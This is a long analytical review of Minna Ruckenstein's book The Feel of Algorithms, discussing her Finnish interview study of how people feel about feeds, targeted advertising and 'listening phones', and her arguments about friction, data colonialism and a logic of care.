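# Minna Ruckenstein's The Feel of Algorithms

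## The book, its Finnish interviews and its three patterns of feeling

*The Feel of Algorithms* (2023) is an anthropological study of how people in Finland experience the algorithms they meet in daily life, such as those that order a Facebook feed, recommend songs or choose advertisements. Its author, Minna Ruckenstein, is professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at the University of Helsinki. Her research draws on anthropology, science and technology studies, economic sociology and consumer research, according to *Minna Ruckenstein*, a 2021 profile from the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik. Vehkoo (2022) interviewed Ruckenstein, who was still writing the book, for *Different Routes*, a series of long reads from the Kone Foundation. The Finnish foundation was then funding her project Algorithmic Culture, which ran from 2019 to 2023.

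Few people who use these services can find out how they work. Companies keep the most influential algorithms secret and change them often, so even specialists in digital marketing have only partial information. Ruckenstein asks how people come to know algorithms under those conditions. The book's thesis is that people know algorithms "by feeling their actions and telling stories about them".

Ruckenstein uses the term "algorithmic folklore" for people's stories, rumours and home-made theories about algorithms. She accepts that many of these are wrong but doesn't treat them as mere ignorance, because an idea about an algorithm changes what people do whether or not it is correct. For example, somebody who thinks that a feed gives less visibility to people who rarely post will post more often.

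Ruckenstein also thinks the critical literature on the data economy deals only superficially with why people put up with tracking and sometimes welcome it. In this literature, Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about surveillance capitalism, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who write about data colonialism, explain how companies turn human activity into profit. Ruckenstein asks people how tracking feels to understand why they tolerate or welcome it.

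The book has five chapters between an introduction and a short closing piece. Ruckenstein sets out her theory in "Structures of Feeling in Algorithmic Culture". She then covers convenience and habit in "Coevolving with Algorithms", unease about being watched in "The Digital Geography of Fear", and irritation and fatigue in "Friction in Algorithmic Relations". In the last chapter, "Care for Algorithmic Futures", she proposes shared responsibility instead of leaving each user to choose and cope alone, according to an unsigned summary of the book on the website Co-liberative Computing.

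### People and code

Ruckenstein follows the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who defines algorithmic systems as "dynamic arrangements of people and code". The people include the engineers who decide what a feed should maximise, the advertisers who pay for places in it, and the users whose clicks change what it shows next. Engineers use "algorithm" more narrowly, for a set of instructions that carries out a task. By that definition, Google Search consists of countless algorithms, and hardly anyone who complains about "the algorithm" means one of them.

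A Finnish dispute from May 2021, which Vehkoo recounts, illustrates the definition. A rumour spread online that the tabloid *Iltalehti* was deleting readers' comments that supported Prime Minister Sanna Marin and other left-wing politicians, and publishing those that favoured the right-wing populist Finns Party. The suspicion had some basis, because *Iltalehti* had outsourced its moderation to Utopia Analytics, a company whose founder and chairman was a Finns Party member of parliament. The company's model did most of the moderating on the site, which received 300,000 to 400,000 comments a month. Human moderators at the news agency STT did the rest, and the model learned from their decisions, including their biases. The newspaper examined its own system and found no evidence of political tuning. Mistaken deletions were typically due to human error.

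Ruckenstein told Vehkoo that the affair was an excellent example of the emotions algorithms evoke. She added that the algorithms she means when discussing emotions exist "in the cultural imagination" and are now detached from what the code does. This distinction matters for the whole book, which covers both the working arrangement of people and code and the algorithm as people picture it. Interviews with users are good evidence of how people picture algorithms but poor evidence of how that arrangement works.

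These systems use data produced by datafication, which means turning parts of life that nobody used to count into data that somebody can analyse and sell. Scanning a photograph is only digitalisation, because it changes the format of something that already existed. Datafication happens when a service records how far a reader gets through a news story, or how many minutes of deep sleep a watch detects. These records can be misleading. *Technological Imaginaries and Technological Determinism* (Granroth, 2020), the master's thesis of the anthropology student who did interviews for Ruckenstein, gives the example of a system that records strong interest in an article when the reader has gone to get a cup of coffee.

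Dataveillance is continuous monitoring by means of such traces. Ruckenstein follows the media scholar José van Dijck in using the word for monitoring that covers everybody, without a purpose fixed in advance, unlike a police wiretap, which targets a particular suspect for a particular reason. For example, Vehkoo explains that Facebook's like button lets the company track recently signed-in users across every other website that carries the button, whether or not they click it.

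### Why Finland

Ruckenstein treats Finland as an exemplary place for such a study. Its roughly 5.5 million people adopted digital services early and have high trust in their public institutions. Nokia, the world's largest maker of mobile phones for more than a decade, left behind considerable engineering skill and a national memory of technology making the country prosperous. The government began an artificial intelligence programme in 2017. Finland is also home to MyData, a movement that wants people to control the data organisations hold about them and to use it for their own purposes. Ruckenstein's Gesellschaft für Informatik profile lists the movement's organisation, MyData Global, among her collaborators.

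Finland makes sense as a hard case because its services work and people trust its institutions, so unease about algorithms is difficult to blame on bad government or poor internet connections. That trust, though, seems to have reduced suspicion of technology firms more than suspicion of the state. Granroth's interviewees worried more about data collection by states than by companies, and several assumed that the law kept companies in check. The worst scenarios they imagined involved a dictatorship, which they thought unlikely in Finland.

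### Thirty-nine interviews

Granroth worked in Helsinki for a project called Becoming Data Citizens, based at Ruckenstein's research centre. In the summer of 2017 she interviewed 25 people with an average user's knowledge of technology, 14 women and 11 men, in their homes, in cafés or at the university. They were between 19 and 56 years old, and most were between 25 and 30. Some had only comprehensive schooling and at least one had a doctorate. The group included a chef, a practical nurse, a photographer, students of several subjects and some unemployed people, one of whom described himself as a free-spirited artist and lifestyle hippy. Granroth wanted people who differed as much as possible, but she started with her own Facebook contacts and found others by referral, which tends to produce a group of similar people.

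Ruckenstein wanted to learn whether people knew what algorithms were, where they had learned about them, when they noticed them, how they reacted, and whether they tried to influence them. Many first noticed algorithms in targeted advertising, so in the summer of 2018 she interviewed nine digital marketers, six men and three women, with an average age of 31. She found them through a Facebook group for marketers, business-school mailing lists and acquaintances. She also re-interviewed five people from the first group who knew something about marketing. In total, she conducted 39 interviews with 34 people.

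Granroth writes that reactions in the first group varied so much that she and Ruckenstein made a survey of emotions one of their methods. The emotional responses disappeared among the marketers, who saw algorithms as tools of the job. This complicates any claim that a whole culture shares feelings about algorithms, although it may only mean that people who use a tool every day have stopped being startled by it. When Granroth asked about the future of society, the two groups gave similar answers.

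Before the book, Ruckenstein and Granroth published an article on the everyday users, *Algorithms, advertising and the intimacy of surveillance* (2020). They reported that consumers wanted contradictory things. Consumers objected to advertising that tracked them, but also expected it to be better at anticipating their needs and plans. Surveillance disturbed them, yet they enjoyed being "seen" by the market. This finding already contains the beginnings of all three of the book's patterns.

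Some of the book's central figures fit this fieldwork. Maisa, whose story of an insurance call opens the book, is a fifty-year-old practical nurse, and Granroth's first group included a practical nurse. Frank, an enthusiast for automated shopping, works in digital marketing, like the second group. Both names are pseudonyms and Granroth anonymised her material, so the match is only probable. The 39 interviews are also unlikely to be the whole basis of the book. Katalin Feher, a media scholar, describes it as "a decade's worth of investigation" in her review, *Minna Ruckenstein, The Feel of Algorithms* (2024), while Granroth's interviewing fell within 2017 and 2018. Ruckenstein's team had meanwhile studied comment moderation, the ethics of artificial intelligence and Algot, a Swedish algorithm that makes decisions on social benefits. The figure of 34 people therefore covers only the best-documented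 part of her material, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the book's sample.

The interview dates and participants' ages also matter. The first 25 people spoke before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had used the data of millions of Facebook users. None of the 25 interviewees was over 56. Ruckenstein told Vehkoo that people fear their ageing parents may click on a link and fall for a scam, but such parents could appear in Granroth's interviews with everyday users only through their children's worries.

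### Is an interview study ethnography?

Granroth calls her material ethnographic. Ethnographers traditionally spend months among people and compare what they do with what they say. Semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings topics but lets the conversation wander, record only what people say. Granroth defends the label by citing the anthropologist Joanne Passaro, who argued that objectivity depends on the theoretical approach rather than on social distance between researcher and researched. Granroth therefore studied people of one nationality with different backgrounds instead of a closed site, and looked for what recurred in their speech.

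This answers the complaint that she was studying her own society, but not the other complaint, that nobody observed the interviewees as they scrolled.

How much that matters depends on the claim. If Ruckenstein wants to show that people make sense of algorithms through stories, interviews are a reasonable place to hear them, even if people tell a researcher who has just asked about algorithms a different story than they would tell a friend. Talk is much weaker evidence for claims about habits, such as how often people click with care to train a feed. There is also a small practical loss, because Granroth deleted her recordings after transcribing them. This protected her interviewees, but anyone who returns to the transcripts to study feeling can't hear how people spoke.

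### From Raymond Williams to pleasure, fear and irritation

Ruckenstein borrows a concept from Raymond Williams (1921–1988), the Welsh critic who helped to found cultural studies, to get from individual reactions to a shared culture. Williams thought that a historian could recover the laws, doctrines and institutions of a period and still miss what it was like to live in it. People of the time also shared a sense of what was normal, shameful or possible, which they had not yet turned into doctrine. He called this a structure of feeling. It is a structure because its elements are connected and influence many people at once, and it is feeling because people live it before they can state it.

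Williams's clearest example comes from early Victorian England, where official morality treated poverty, debt and illegitimacy as the failures of particular people. He argued in *Marxism and Literature* (1977) that in the fiction of Dickens and Emily Brontë, exposure and isolation are the general condition, and debt or illegitimacy are instances of it. The novels expressed this feeling when hardly anyone had yet put it into a theory of society.

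Ruckenstein wants to do something similar with people who grumble alone at their screens. She holds that their reactions are "not simply individual responses" and that they support a more general account. Williams worked from published, widely read novels, whereas Ruckenstein works from conversations, so her case for a shared structure rests on the same feeling turning up in person after person. In Granroth's part of the material, many of those people were friends of friends in one city.

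Williams also sorted cultural forms by their place in time. Dominant forms prevail now. Residual forms took shape in the past but remain active, as organised religion did in the Britain he wrote about. Emergent forms are new meanings and practices still in the making. He used "oppositional" separately, for forms that challenge the dominant order. Residual and emergent forms might challenge that order or coexist with it.

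Ruckenstein keeps Williams's dominant and emergent structures, calling the latter "emerging", and replaces his residual structure with an oppositional one. Her dominant structure is pleasure, usually mild. She told Vehkoo that the most common response to algorithms has to do with convenience and "just feeling good or right", as when banking or ordering food takes no effort. The oppositional structure is fear of hacking, of privacy violations and of where the internet is heading. The emerging structure is irritation, for instance at systems that sort people by little more than age, gender and place of residence. Ruckenstein finds irritation the most interesting of the three because it pushes people to put into words what annoys them about the algorithm, which brings them closer to its logic.

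The substitution makes Ruckenstein's set of terms less consistent than Williams's. His three terms all place feelings in time, whereas hers also distinguish feelings that support the way things are from those that resist it. She also has no term for what people have inherited, though "residual" would have suited both digital fear and the hope that machines will take over dreary errands. That hope is much older than Facebook, as she points out in the introduction, and her account of digital fear builds on the geographer Hille Koskela's research in the 1990s into how fear kept women out of parts of the city at night.

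In exchange, her scheme stays close to what people told her. It sorts feelings rather than people, so the consumers Ruckenstein and Granroth described, who resented the tracking but also wanted it to understand them better, fit into all three structures.

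## Convenience and fear: the marketer, the insurance call and the listening phone

### Frank's bargain

The book's clearest example of pleasure is Frank, a growth hacker, or marketer who experiments with ways to win customers quickly and cheaply. Frank likes the idea that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could learn what he wants from a few purchases and then find the cheapest option before he asks. He would be relieved never to think about detergent again. He would willingly hand over the private information this requires, because he believes that services and advertisements improve as a system learns more about him.

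Granroth quotes a growth hacker who is probably the same man. In return for home delivery, he told her, "I am ready to let go of my privacy that much." He had learned from an article that Alexa could do shopping, so people pick up hopes about algorithms from stories, as well as fears.

Frank has reasons for his enthusiasm. Algorithms help people catch the right bus, meet others who share their interests and get a diagnosis for a serious disease. The systems also depend on cooperation like his, since they learn from what users give them. A critic of the data economy could say that companies promised Frank convenience and he fell for it, but Ruckenstein thinks this explains too little. It doesn't explain why people who know the business, as Frank does, keep supplying the data.

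Most people cooperate less enthusiastically than he does. In Co-liberative Computing's summary of the chapter "Coevolving with Algorithms", people scroll, click and upload out of habit, and many also try to train their feeds by clicking carefully and blocking what they dislike. When a user hides a post, the service records this and changes what it shows later, and the user notices and adjusts again. A mathematician in Granroth's first group thought carefully about what he said and did on social media because he saw no other way to influence the data about him. This control is limited, since users can teach a feed to show fewer football clips but can't change what the company wants the feed to achieve.

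Frank's belief about data has some support. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) used artificial users who revealed interests to Amazon's Echo speakers, and compared the web advertisements they saw with those shown to control users. Amazon and other companies collected data from the interactions, and the interests they inferred influenced the advertisements. As many as 41 advertisers matched their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, with Amazon's, and also with those of 247 other third parties. Frank describes a bargain between himself and an assistant, without mentioning these other companies. The experiment also offers no evidence that he would get cheaper detergent.

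The marketers whom Granroth interviewed in 2018 thought that other people felt uneasy because they didn't understand how targeting works. But the marketers didn't fully understand it either, and sometimes had to guess how an algorithm worked and test what got results. One of them was promoting a small techno festival and wanted to reach people who liked two clubs on Facebook. The clubs had about 16,000 and 20,000 likes, too few to target, so he hoped to build a "look-alike audience". To do this, a marketer uploads, say, 1,000 email addresses, and Facebook finds perhaps 800 matching profiles, works out what these people have in common and shows the advertisement to others like them. The festival's promoter had only names from the attendance lists of one club's events, so he planned to guess the addresses, using the format of the email addresses that Facebook had once given all its users.

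When Granroth asked the marketer what this meant for privacy, he became awkward, and after a while said it was no different from somebody stalking an ex on Facebook. He knew far more about the mechanism than an ordinary user, but he had no good answer to the objections that people on his list might have. The calm that Granroth found among marketers didn't always mean they approved. A manager at an IT-security company thought it unethical to tailor advertisements to personality, for instance by telling people with low self-esteem that they are fat and lazy if they don't go to the gym.

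### The insurance call

Maisa, the practical nurse, wrote on Facebook that one of her children had broken an ankle. When a second child later broke an ankle too, she posted again, wondering how such bad luck was possible. That day an insurance salesperson contacted her and offered extra accident cover, "because an ankle may break". Maisa suspected that the company had somehow learned of her posts.

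The insurer probably had not used Maisa's Facebook posts. Ruckenstein accepts that the story may not be strictly factual, and notes that current regulations forbid Finnish insurers to use people's Facebook posts for personalised marketing. The insurer could have broken the rules, but coincidence is enough to explain the call. Insurers contact many people, a broken ankle is an obvious example of an accident, and Maisa would probably not have remembered the remark if her children had been well that week. She may also have misremembered details, such as whether the two events happened on the same day.

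Ruckenstein keeps Maisa's story because people in interviews tell stories, including urban legends, to stress what matters to them. Maisa was worried that a company might act on family news she had shared with friends, and she could not tell from her end of the conversation whether it had.

Maisa was probably wrong about her Facebook posts, but insurers were looking for ways to learn about customers' daily lives, including things she might have preferred to keep private. A saleswoman in Granroth's second group had worked on a pilot with an insurance company that would let customers earn discounts by living healthily. She imagined smartwatches supplying the evidence, such as 10,000 steps a day, and saw that the same data could count against somebody who smoked or never exercised. Granroth wondered whether such discounts would lead to insurers continuously calculating each customer's risk.

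### The listening phone

Stories about eavesdropping phones are common in Ruckenstein's material. Two friends talk about a brand of sneakers on a walk, then one of them opens Facebook and sees an advertisement for those sneakers. People have different theories of how the phone listens, but they all treat a strange coincidence as evidence. Granroth heard a related story in which Facebook suggested that a user add someone they had only just met as a friend, although the two had no mutual friends on the site.

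Ruckenstein calls the belief an affective fact, something that feels true to people although there is no evidence for it. She told Vehkoo that denial makes an affective fact stronger. When Facebook says it doesn't eavesdrop, people think eavesdropping is exactly the kind of thing it would do. Logically, a denial should leave the belief unchanged, because a company that listened would deny it as firmly as one that didn't. But the denial may remind people who already distrust Facebook why they do. People also saw the advertisement themselves, and Facebook can offer nothing as vivid against the belief.

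The belief is widespread outside Finland. *My phone must be listening!* (Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 886 smartphone users from spring 2023. In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that phone listening explained an advertisement that seemed to follow from a conversation, compared with 55.8% in the Netherlands and 57.1% in Poland. Belief was stronger among people who had often noticed such advertisements or heard about them from others, and among those who tended to believe in conspiracies generally. It was not significantly related to how tech-savvy people considered themselves.

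The link with other people's experiences fits Ruckenstein's idea of algorithmic folklore, although believers may pay more attention to such stories. Segijn and colleagues questioned people only once, so they can't tell whether the belief or the stories came first, or whether a denial changes anyone's mind.

They also asked whether the match might be chance, whether the conversation might make people notice an advertisement they would have seen anyway, or whether earlier searches and purchases might have informed the advertiser. In all three countries, people on average rated their earlier online activities as a more likely cause than listening. But when Americans who had experienced such an advertisement explained it in their own words, 47.2% mentioned listening and only 21% mentioned data. Many people seem to find both explanations plausible but think of listening first, so the term "affective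 fact" makes their belief in listening sound firmer than it often is.

Segijn and colleagues note that a phone could technically eavesdrop. According to a CNET article, *No, your iPhone isn't listening to you*, a 2018 study at Northeastern University found no covert listening, but it did find a handful of cases in which screen recordings, images or videos went to third parties. The article calls the study definitive and says no one has superseded it. However, the study is now eight years old, and its failure to find covert listening can't rule it out for every app.

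In 2023 the American broadcaster Cox Media Group promoted a service called "Active Listening", which it said used artificial intelligence to target local advertisements at people based on conversations their smart devices had captured. Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You?* (2026) reports that the service actually used email lists from data brokers and no voice recordings.

On 27 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) finalised orders that require Cox and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived their customers. According to Radio & Television Business Report's *FTC, CMG Settle ‘Active Listening’ Customer Dupe Claims* (2026), the firms had also falsely said that consumers had opted in. Rijo (2026), in *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, breaks the total into one sum of $880,000 and two of $25,000.

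The case suggests that it isn't only naive people who believe in listening phones. The customers were buying a marketing service, so the idea was credible enough to sell to people in business. Until the deception came to light, believers could also cite a media company's own sales material, which is better evidence than a coincidence with sneakers.

*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that smart devices can secretly record private conversations and in some documented cases do. The Echo researchers also cite earlier work on speakers that switched on by mistake and on conversations that reached strangers. This is a good reason to be careful about where one puts a smart speaker, but there is no credible evidence that phones routinely use their owners' conversations to target advertisements.

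### The digital geography of fear

Readers who suspected *Iltalehti* of political censorship in 2021 got a fuller answer than Facebook's users did. An editor, Perttu Kauppinen, started answering the dozens of questions readers sent. Many of them could see the decisions on their own comments and whether a human or the model had made each one. The newspaper investigated itself, so its finding of no political tuning isn't independent. But readers could check part of the answer against what had happened to their comments, which Facebook's users couldn't do with the company's denial.

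Ruckenstein places suspicions like these in a "digital geography of fear". She draws on research by Hille Koskela, who found that women's space in the city was more limited than men's. Women feared parks and dark alleys although, statistically, more violence against women happens in homes. This fear restricted women's lives even when nothing had happened to them.

Both points also apply online. Some people keep quiet there because they fear hate speech and harassment that they have never experienced. Many worry about the microphone, but Ruckenstein observes that they are not similarly suspicious of Facebook's like button, which also tracks them. The button is familiar and friendly, rather as a home is. The comparison is weaker for escape. A woman who avoids a park can usually take another street, though the detour is a burden, but Granroth's interviewees saw no such alternative to digital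 services and compared leaving them to moving to a cabin in the woods and giving up electricity.

Finns describe the resulting mood with the verb *kuumottaa*, roughly "to heat up", which Ruckenstein says has no direct English translation. People who use it know that digital developments have bad effects and are frustrated that they can do little about them. Co-liberative Computing attributes the usage to younger people in particular. Ruckenstein finds the word useful because it describes unease that people can feel without a definite threat or a specific suspicion about any company.

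Many people try to protect themselves by installing ad blockers, opening fake accounts or using a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. These measures make them feel safer, but each user has to do the work, and the business of tracking stays the same. One of Granroth's interviewees instead reported misuse of information to consumer protection officials in the European Union.

Others had given up. Some told Granroth that they tried to ignore how much platforms knew, because being scared or angry would make their lives harder and change nothing. One thought it was too late to stop, since the services already had all the information. A cook did leave Facebook and other social media, but she returned after six months, partly because she was no longer hearing about birthdays and events. She was still reluctant to use the services, and a company that counts only its active users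 would miss that.

### Are stories a source of knowledge?

Ruckenstein's case for treating anecdotes as a source of knowledge has four premises:

1. Because companies keep their systems secret, users can't find out how they work by inspecting them.
2. The systems react to what people do, and people notice, for instance when information they gave a service comes back as an advertisement.
3. People turn what they notice into stories, and as they exchange these, private impressions become a common understanding.
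4. What people believe about a system changes how they use it, and so changes the system itself.

Secrecy explains why people rely on anecdotes, but it doesn't make the anecdotes reliable. People can get good evidence from the reactions they notice if they can repeat the test, as they do when they train a feed, but Maisa could not repeat hers.

Exchanging stories can mislead too, because people retell the one conversation that was followed by an advertisement and forget the hundreds that weren't. Ruckenstein also told Vehkoo that people still observe and feel these things largely in private and have yet to turn them into shared culture, so there may be less common understanding than she needs for her argument. Folklore is worth studying because beliefs affect behaviour, but that doesn't make it knowledge.

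The argument is stronger if it separates knowing how a system works from knowing one's own position towards it: what the company can see, what the user can find out, and whether she can refuse or object. Maisa was probably wrong about how the insurer came to contact her, but right that she couldn't trace what companies knew about her. People who suspect their phones of listening are very likely wrong about the microphone, though they are right that advertisers know a great deal about them by means they can't see. Their mistake can still lead them to guard against the wrong thing, for example by leaving the phone in another room before a private talk but staying signed in to Facebook while browsing.

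Frank's feeling of ease, by contrast, did nothing to alert him to the dozens of advertisers behind the assistant. He was broadly right that data improves targeting, but his picture of his own position was too simple. Fear can mislead people about their position too. The fearful seem perceptive here partly because users really are at a disadvantage. A person who suspects every company of hiding something will often be right, without having learned anything from the particular advertisement or telephone call.

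A better test is whether the feeling changes when the person's position changes. At first, *Iltalehti*'s readers were right that they couldn't see who had deleted their comments or why. Many of them then got an answer by complaining. This counts in favour of rumours, and Ruckenstein's argument could make more of it. Anyone who had seen the decisions and still felt that they were hidden would have been mistaken about their own position as well as about the machine. Vehkoo doesn't report whether the answers calmed the readers.

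## Irritation: badly aimed advertisements and the case for care

Ruckenstein found a lot of irritation about advertisements for pregnancy tests. Vehkoo writes that advertisements stand out most when they touch a vulnerability. A woman who has tried for years to have a child notices advertisements for fertility treatments, and so does a woman who has never wanted children. A balding man notices advertisements for hair implants. Each of them may feel spied on.

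Ruckenstein thinks the explanation is much simpler. She told Vehkoo that Finnish datasets are too small for advertisers to single out a woman who wants to get pregnant, so they target people by age, gender and place of residence. Suppose an advertiser advertises an ovulation test to 50,000 women in their early thirties around Helsinki, and one in twenty is having trouble conceiving. Those 2,500 women will find the advertisement uncannily well targeted, although the advertiser knows no more about them than about the rest.

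It also matters where the advertisement appears. A woman hardly notices a fertility clinic's poster in the street unless she is looking for a clinic. On social media, the advertisement appears among posts that algorithms have selected for her, so she takes it more personally. Ruckenstein writes that advertising "pushes its way into an intimate space". *Triggers of a sense of dataveillance* (Odermatt, 2025), a diary study, found that whether everyday events make people feel monitored depends on what they already imagine about monitoring and how visible it is. An advertisement in a feed is very visible, even if it is based only on her birth year.

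Ruckenstein's account probably leaves out some of the data, though. Granroth adds a person's latest web search to the list, and according to Co-liberative Computing's summary of the book, a single search can lead to weeks of irrelevant advertisements. A small population makes it hard to assemble a large group of similar people, as the techno promoter found, but a company can still follow one browser from a search to a feed. One woman may therefore see the ovulation test because she looked it up last week, and her neighbour may see it because she is 32, but neither can tell which reason applies to her.

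### The intimacy of surveillance

Ruckenstein and Granroth based their 2020 article on how everyday users reacted to advertisements like these. Its main concept is the "intimacy of surveillance", a phrase Ruckenstein takes from Josh Berson. It refers to corporate monitoring that comes close enough to people's private lives to both disturb and please them.

In *The market that fails to see*, a conference paper on the same theme, Ruckenstein describes what separates the two reactions. Advertisements that repeat what a person has already done make people feel stalked. Others rely on crude categories, so young women get advertisements for dating sites and pregnancy tests, and women over forty get them for anti-wrinkle cream. Even so, her interviewees typically thought targeted advertising was better than untargeted advertising. They were pleased when an advertisement didn't stand out and anticipated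 a wish before it had fully formed, and they sometimes bought something.

An advertiser presumably needs to know more about people to anticipate what they want than to show them advertisements based on yesterday's search. Advertisements that people like may therefore depend on more surveillance than those that offend them, so people's discomfort is a poor measure of how much a company knows about them. Interviews are also likely to bring up mostly badly aimed advertisements, because people can say little about advertisements they didn't recognize as such.

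Ruckenstein and Granroth treat wanting both less tracking and better advertisements as a contradiction. Granroth's thesis suggests a less puzzling reading. People did not want companies to collect more data, but they thought they could not prevent it, and some didn't necessarily want to. They hoped companies would at least make better use of the data they had. Those who felt unable to stop the collection wanted better advertisements as a second best, and it would be wrong to count them among the people who welcome surveillance.

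Ruckenstein and Granroth end the article with the much larger claim that public culture is undermined when users try to work out what the systems are doing "typically alone with their devices". They call the resulting distress and paranoia a sign of "failed social arrangements in need of urgent repair". Their twenty-five interviews, mostly with people in their late twenties, can establish that such distress exists and what sets it off, but showing that public culture is in decline would take a comparison with an earlier time or another place.

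### What people object to

People who complain about music recommendations feel that the service understands them too poorly, which is the reverse of the complaint about spying. Vehkoo gives the example of a Spotify listener with sophisticated tastes who resents being offered Ed Sheeran and asks why a supposedly personal service misjudges his taste. Ruckenstein's team found that users often want algorithms to be more human, and intuitive enough to understand a person at exactly the right moment. She describes this active longing for human traits as new in people's relationship with machines.

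Ruckenstein also thinks that people expect far too much of algorithms. Developers' marketing always promises a little more than the product can do, and the media often exaggerate those promises. If Facebook announces that it can detect when young people are emotionally vulnerable, outsiders can't check whether it's true. The Spotify listener is therefore making an ordinary consumer complaint: he was sold a personalized service and got a generic one.

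Irritation interests Ruckenstein most because irritated people say what is wrong. A person who suspects her phone of listening has a theory about how the company got its information. A woman annoyed by advertisements for pregnancy tests objects to the assumption that a woman of thirty must be thinking about babies, and her objection applies to everyone the advertiser has put in the same group. Ruckenstein thinks such complaints expose the stereotypes that algorithmic systems repeat, including a strict division of people into men and women.

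This is valuable criticism, but it is a less reliable way of learning how the systems work. A woman who concludes from an advertisement that the advertiser knows only her age and gender understands the algorithm better than before, but she understands it less well if she concludes that somebody has read her messages. People can also draw sound and doubtful conclusions at the same time. *Awareness of digital commercial profiling among adolescents in Finland* (2023) reports on eight focus groups with 38 people aged 13 to 16. The participants correctly traced targeted advertisements to their earlier online activity, but also believed that data on their spoken conversations played a part.

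Irritation can also fade into a feeling that is harder to articulate. Co-liberative Computing describes "algorithm fatigue", in which people grow tired of correcting systems that are slow to change. Some share less or leave. In *Time to re-humanize algorithmic systems*, Ruckenstein (2022) complains that hardly anyone acknowledges the hours users spend adjusting to such systems and tinkering with them. People who have given up on that work may have the best-founded criticism but no longer voice it.

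Another problem with treating irritation as a complaint about bad categories is that the advertisement can also hurt people it targets correctly. It may well hurt a woman who is trying to have a child more than one who doesn't want children. Better categories would help only the woman who doesn't want children, because the other objects to a stranger raising the subject at all.

### Friction and data colonialism

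Designers call anything that slows a user down "friction", such as an extra click or a form. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, whom Ruckenstein cites in her introduction, describes a vision of "frictionless living" in which designers aim "to gratify us before we know our desires". Frank's automatically ordered detergent would be a modest example.

Ruckenstein takes her concept of friction from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, for whom friction also makes movement possible. A wheel needs the resistance of the road to move forward. In *Friction* (2005), Tsing studied the destruction of the rainforest in Indonesian Borneo. Foreign demand for timber took effect there through deals with officials, soldiers and villagers, who changed what happened and sometimes obstructed it. The campaigns to save the forest also depended on awkward alliances between village elders, student hikers and national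 activists, who had quite different ideas of what a forest was.

An American platform likewise reaches people in Finland only through Finnish advertisers, small Finnish datasets and the habits of Finnish users. The pregnancy-test advertisement is one result. A woman who hides it in irritation helps the system by training it, while one who posts less or closes her account hinders it. Tsing's concept of friction covers both responses, whereas "resistance" would fit only the second. It also suggests a drawback of frictionless design, because users who never run into problems have fewer occasions to notice that anyone is collecting their data.

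Ruckenstein uses friction to qualify the data colonialism thesis of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. They argue that companies now appropriate everyday social life as colonial powers once appropriated land and labour. In their account, the United States and China lead this extraction, both worldwide and among their own populations. They call the result "the capitalization of human life without limit".

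Ruckenstein accepts much of this. Many people in her research resented that companies got most of the benefit from their data. The idea of friction also explains how the arrangement lasts from day to day. People get bus times and contact with friends out of it, and they tolerate, complain about or work around the rest. Paasonen and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Intimate Infrastructures We Depend upon*, an interview study, about attachments to data-driven services, which are full of friction and inconvenience. They distinguish what matters to people from "what they simply need to live with", and ask how the vulnerabilities are distributed among people.

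Ruckenstein disputes the idea of a power without limits. Discussing Cambridge Analytica with Vehkoo, she called the case a scandal but warned against assuming that data and technology have a straightforward power over people. Her 2022 essay criticises pessimistic scenarios that assume the loss of human autonomy without asking whether, how and in which situations it has happened. The essay doesn't name Couldry and Mejias, but the criticism applies to any account in which companies capture life completely. A company that keeps offering pregnancy tests to women who don't want them has collected a great deal of data without understanding these women.

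Couldry and Mejias could reply that companies don't need to understand people to profit from them. A platform earns money even from badly aimed advertisements, as long as advertisers keep buying them. Colonial administrations also sorted people into crude categories and still ruled and taxed them. Friction is a good argument against the belief that companies know and control their users, but a weak one against the claim that they take people's data and profit from it.

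### From choice to care

The book's last chapter contrasts two ways of dealing with these troubles. Under a logic of choice, each user has to learn the settings, weigh the risks and decide well, and is to blame if something goes wrong. Co-liberative Computing reports Ruckenstein's objection that digital systems are everywhere and hard to avoid, so real choice is disappearing. Under a logic of care, responsibility is shared. Those who build and run the systems would take account of differences between people, explain more clearly what the systems do, let users correct them, and treat worries and frustrations as signs of what needs to change.

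The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol had drawn the same contrast in *The Logic of Care* (2008), a study of people with diabetes. A clinic that treats patients as customers gives them the facts and leaves them to choose and to bear the consequences. Mol argued that in good treatment, patient and nurse keep adjusting insulin, meals and targets as the body responds, and they take a bad reading as a reason to try something else rather than to find fault. Mol also co-edited *Care in Practice* (2010), a collection about tinkering in clinics, homes and farms. In *Care in STS*, Lindén and Lydahl (2021) recall that around that time care "seemed to be on everybody's lips" in science and technology studies.

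The idea is harder to apply to a social media feed than to a clinic. A nurse and a patient both want the patient to be well, but a platform makes more money when people stay longer. Vehkoo recalls that in 2017 Netflix's official Twitter account named sleep as a competitor. Besides tinkering, care on Ruckenstein's terms would therefore need somebody with the power to make companies act against their short-term interest.

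Her argument for collective remedies is stronger. In her course on emotions and technology in Helsinki, students come up with ways to manage their own use of persuasive services, and she asks them whether the problem might not be them. The companies do everything they can to keep people on their services, and she thinks it is too much to ask users, especially children, to regulate themselves. Leaving is also easier for people who have other things to focus on, so a policy of self-control favours those who are already better off. Ruckenstein wants users to move beyond complaining about their own habits and together demand something better from the companies.

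People would gain what she calls "breathing space", or room to reflect, resist pressure and set their own goals. This makes autonomy a matter of degree and context. *Dimensions of autonomy in human–algorithm relations*, by Savolainen and Ruckenstein (2022), describes two sides of it. Instrumental autonomy is the ability to make informed choices and pursue one's goals within technical constraints that one only partly knows. Intimate autonomy concerns what people find disturbing or comforting when a system comes close to their minds and bodies. A woman who knows exactly how to hide a fertility advertisement has plenty of instrumental autonomy, but she may still have very little intimate autonomy if the subject keeps coming up on bad days.

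Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, interviewed editors-in-chief and technologists about personalised news. They distinguish three senses of autonomy (freedom of choice, authenticity and responsiveness to reasons) and conclude that personalisation can enhance or impede a reader's autonomy depending on which sense is meant. Anyone who argues that a feed should give people more autonomy therefore has to say which kind and for whom.

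### Who would have to do what?

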